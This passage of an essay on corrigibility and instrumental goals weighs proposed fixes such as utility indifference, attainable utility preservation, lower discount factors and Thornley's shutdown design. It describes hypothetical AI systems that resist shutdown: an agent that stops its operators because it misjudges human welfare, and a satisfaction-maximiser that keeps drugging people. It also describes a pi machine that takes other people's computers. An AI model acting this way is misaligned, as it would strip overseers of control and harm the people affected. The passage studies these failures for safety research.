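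The limits are broader for a chef who works in a restaurant and wants only its long-term success. When she gets an order for a cake, she doesn't know what later customers will want, so she avoids wasting anything that later orders might need. Other chefs are working too, so she puts the eggs back where they can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every order, which makes them convergent sub-goals. But she has no reason to hoard them, and may even clean a counter for another chef.

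Wentworth and Lorell then suggest leaving out the final goal. A machine might treat every task as a sub-goal of some unknown goal, and avoid interfering with what other agents commonly need. They expect such a machine to be corrigible in a general way and easy for others to predict.

Their readers raised several objections:

- The chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. One critic predicted that an agent without that shared aim would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to let anyone else use them. Wentworth answered that it would build them only in ways that didn't interfere with other agents' plans.
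- Strict limits might paralyse the machine. A corrigible assistant that is unsure whether an action is too drastic can ask the person it works for, but this machine might not work for anyone.
- A head chef sometimes has to close the restaurant for renovation, which stops all the other chefs from working.
- When a camper played loud dance music in the woods at night, his friends thought it was harmless because no people were nearby. One of them was upset on behalf of the sleeping squirrels. The machine still has to care about someone before it will count them among those it shouldn't disturb.
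- The approach breaks down in policing and war, where getting in the way of other people's plans is the purpose.

Another reader thought the proposal resembled attainable utility preservation. Both protect the ability to pursue many goals, but Turner's formula protects the agent's own ability, while the chef protects everyone's. If a robot locked the other chefs out and kept the kitchen as it was, its own auxiliary values might hardly change.

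The first objection seems the most serious. The cook spares the eggs because he needs them for the cake, and Hibbard's equations already account for this. A history in which he has cocoa but no eggs has a low value v, because it rarely leads to a cake. The limits on a sub-goal therefore come from the final goal, and they protect only what that goal needs. The pi machine, for example, protects the computers it steals but not their owners. If designers leave out the final goal, they have to supply the limits themselves, perhaps as stored numbers like the Othello program's weights.

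Fourie also treats instrumental goals as a distinct kind of thing, but he doesn't expect them to be benign. On his Aristotelian account, some follow necessarily from the end people give a system, the time available and the surroundings. Others arise by accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, two AI systems that work well separately might interact in a way that neither set of designers foresaw. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as structural features rather than try to remove them like software bugs. He suggests, among other things, shortening the period over which a system plans.

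Lowering the discount factor would work on the pi machine, which left other people's computers alone once the factor was below one third, but it would also make the machine useless for any project that requires patience. Fourie is right that designers can't expect to foresee every accident, but "cannot eliminate" is too strong for necessary sub-goals. Whether a sub-goal is necessary depends on the agent's end and circumstances, and utility indifference changes the end just enough that the agent no longer needs to block the shutdown button to achieve it.

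### When nobody can check the utility function

Most of these designs fit Hibbard's description. Utility indifference adds a correction to the utility function, attainable utility preservation subtracts a penalty from the reward, and a lower discount factor shortens the agent's planning. These changes work whether or not we count staying switched on as a goal. Thornley's agent fits less well, since no single utility function ranks all its possible trajectories. But in practice its choices look like those of a maximiser that believes it can't affect when it will be shut down.

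The designers do need the forecast that Omohundro and Bostrom made. They add a correction for the shutdown button because they expect machines with many different utility functions to block it, including functions the designers would have written only by mistake. A function that counts digits of pi would not, by itself, give anyone a reason to add the correction.

For example, the proof for utility indifference never uses the content of the normal utility function, Thornley's argument works for an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, and Turner drew his auxiliary goals at random. By contrast, Hibbard's conclusions about human health and extinction depend on how the utility function values them. Suppose his acting agent wrongly predicts that people would rate life with a drug in the water supply at 0.9, while they rate life without it at 0.6. If its operators try to switch it off, it has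 a reason to stop them, because it calculates that this would leave everyone worse off. Utility indifference would remove that reason, even if nobody had found the mistake beforehand.

Thorstad doubts that designers need to go this far. His dog drops disgusting things when told to, although it would rather eat them. Similarly, a machine that cares about people could treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10, a catastrophe −1,000 and being off 0. If the request raises the machine's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%, the value of carrying on falls from about 9 to about −40, and the machine shuts down willingly.

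This works if the machine's utility function rates the catastrophe as very bad. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure how to do it. It would accept evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty about what people want with incomplete preferences, so that safety doesn't depend on either alone.

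If designers could verify that a machine's values were right, they would have little use for a shutdown button, and the safety tax would be a waste. Without that assurance, they still have to get details such as the definition of shutdown or the caution setting right, but these are much smaller things to check than a model of everything people value. A button also can't undo what a machine has already done. If the microbe released to clean the oceans turns out to be deadly, it will keep spreading even if the machine shuts down as soon as its operators ask.
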